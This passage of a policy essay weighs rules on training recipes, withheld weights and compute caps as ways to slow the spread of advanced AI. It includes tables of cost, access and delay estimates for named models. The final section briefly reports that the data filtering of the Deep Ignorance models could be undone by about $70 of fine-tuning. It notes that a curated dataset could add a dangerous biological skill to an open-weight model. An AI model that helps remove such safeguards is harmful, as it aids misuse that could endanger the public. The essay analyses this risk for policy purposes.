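Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing concentrates power even more, because a private company controlled by between one and ten people could end up with the most powerful technology in history. That is a reason to stop everyone from building it, as their treaty would, but not a reason to let the same companies carry on while publishing less. Chip controls have a similar drawback, since Bostrom's argument implies that if recipes were free and chips were scarce, whoever already owned the chips would have the advantage.

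### What each design would change, by cost

How long a rule on recipes could delay an outsider depends on how much the recipe saves. If an outsider without the recipe needs *s* times as much money to reach the same ability, and the price of training falls by a factor of three each year, the outsider catches up after log *s* ÷ log 3 years. The table gives this delay for several estimates of what private knowledge is worth.

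| What the withheld knowledge is | Saving (*s*) | Delay if outsiders lack it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings, at Cottier's 8% of compute | 1.09 | 1 month |
| A company's private information, as Redwood Research guesses | 1.26 | 2.5 months |
| All the gains that Moonshot claims for Kimi K3 over its predecessor | 2.5 | 10 months |
| An advance as large as the transformer, the design behind modern language models | 7.2 | 22 months |
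| Every experiment, at OpenAI's 2024 spending ratio | 10.4 | 26 months |

The last row is an upper limit, for the reasons given in the section on costs, and advances like the transformer are rare. For an ordinary recipe, the delay is probably between one month and a year. The calculation also assumes that published methods keep improving at the same rate, which a very broad agreement might prevent.

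The next table covers the cost levels from the earlier section and two additional cases: the leading withheld models of 2026, and a narrow dangerous skill added to an existing open-weight model.

| Model | Who can have one now | What would change this | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, $73 | Almost anyone | Nothing | – |
| Olmo 3 32B, $2–3 million | Anyone, by download | Nothing, though a low compute cap would limit retraining with other data | About 4 years at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP |
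| Apertus 70B and GPT-4, $12–112 million | Anyone, by downloading a model at least as good | As for Olmo 3 | Up to about 7 years at that cap |
| Grok 4, $490–930 million | Probably anyone with $1 million of chips, through Kimi K3 | A compute cap, for training only | Until about 2029 at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Leading withheld models, perhaps $1.2–4.6 billion | Their developers | Withholding weights keeps out nearly everyone; withholding the recipe slows rich rivals | 1–26 months from the recipe |
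| A dangerous skill added to an open-weight model, under $1 million | Depends on who has the data and method | Withholding that part of the recipe | Unknown |

A rule on recipes comes too late to change who can have the abilities of any model up to Grok 4's level, because somebody has already released weights that are probably as good. A cap on compute could still stop people from training a new model of that kind without the original developer's exclusions. The years in the table estimate how long better methods would take to shrink a run of that size until nobody would notice it, or in Grok 4's case until it fits under the cap. They extrapolate a threefold yearly gain far into the future, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

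A rule on recipes would matter more for the leading withheld models. Very few organisations could pay for the final training run, and a small group that wanted to do harm could not. The recipe would mainly help other large companies and some governments, and withholding it would delay them by months. That delay may be useful if the leader intends to spend it on safety work, as in Bostrom's example. It would be much less useful if Moonshot or another rival released weights of similar strength in the meantime, so the agreement would need to include Chinese developers as well as American ones. Ai2's participation would make little difference for these models.

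A recipe could matter most to small groups in the dangerous-skill row, where the need for computing power is almost no barrier. The attack on the filtered Deep Ignorance models would cost about $70 in rented chips, and the scarce part was the training text. If a small team can download a capable base model, a curated dataset and training method for a dangerous biological task could be most of what it still lacks, and no compute threshold would catch such a recipe. EleutherAI and its partners already require researchers to apply for access to the sensitive documents behind their filter.
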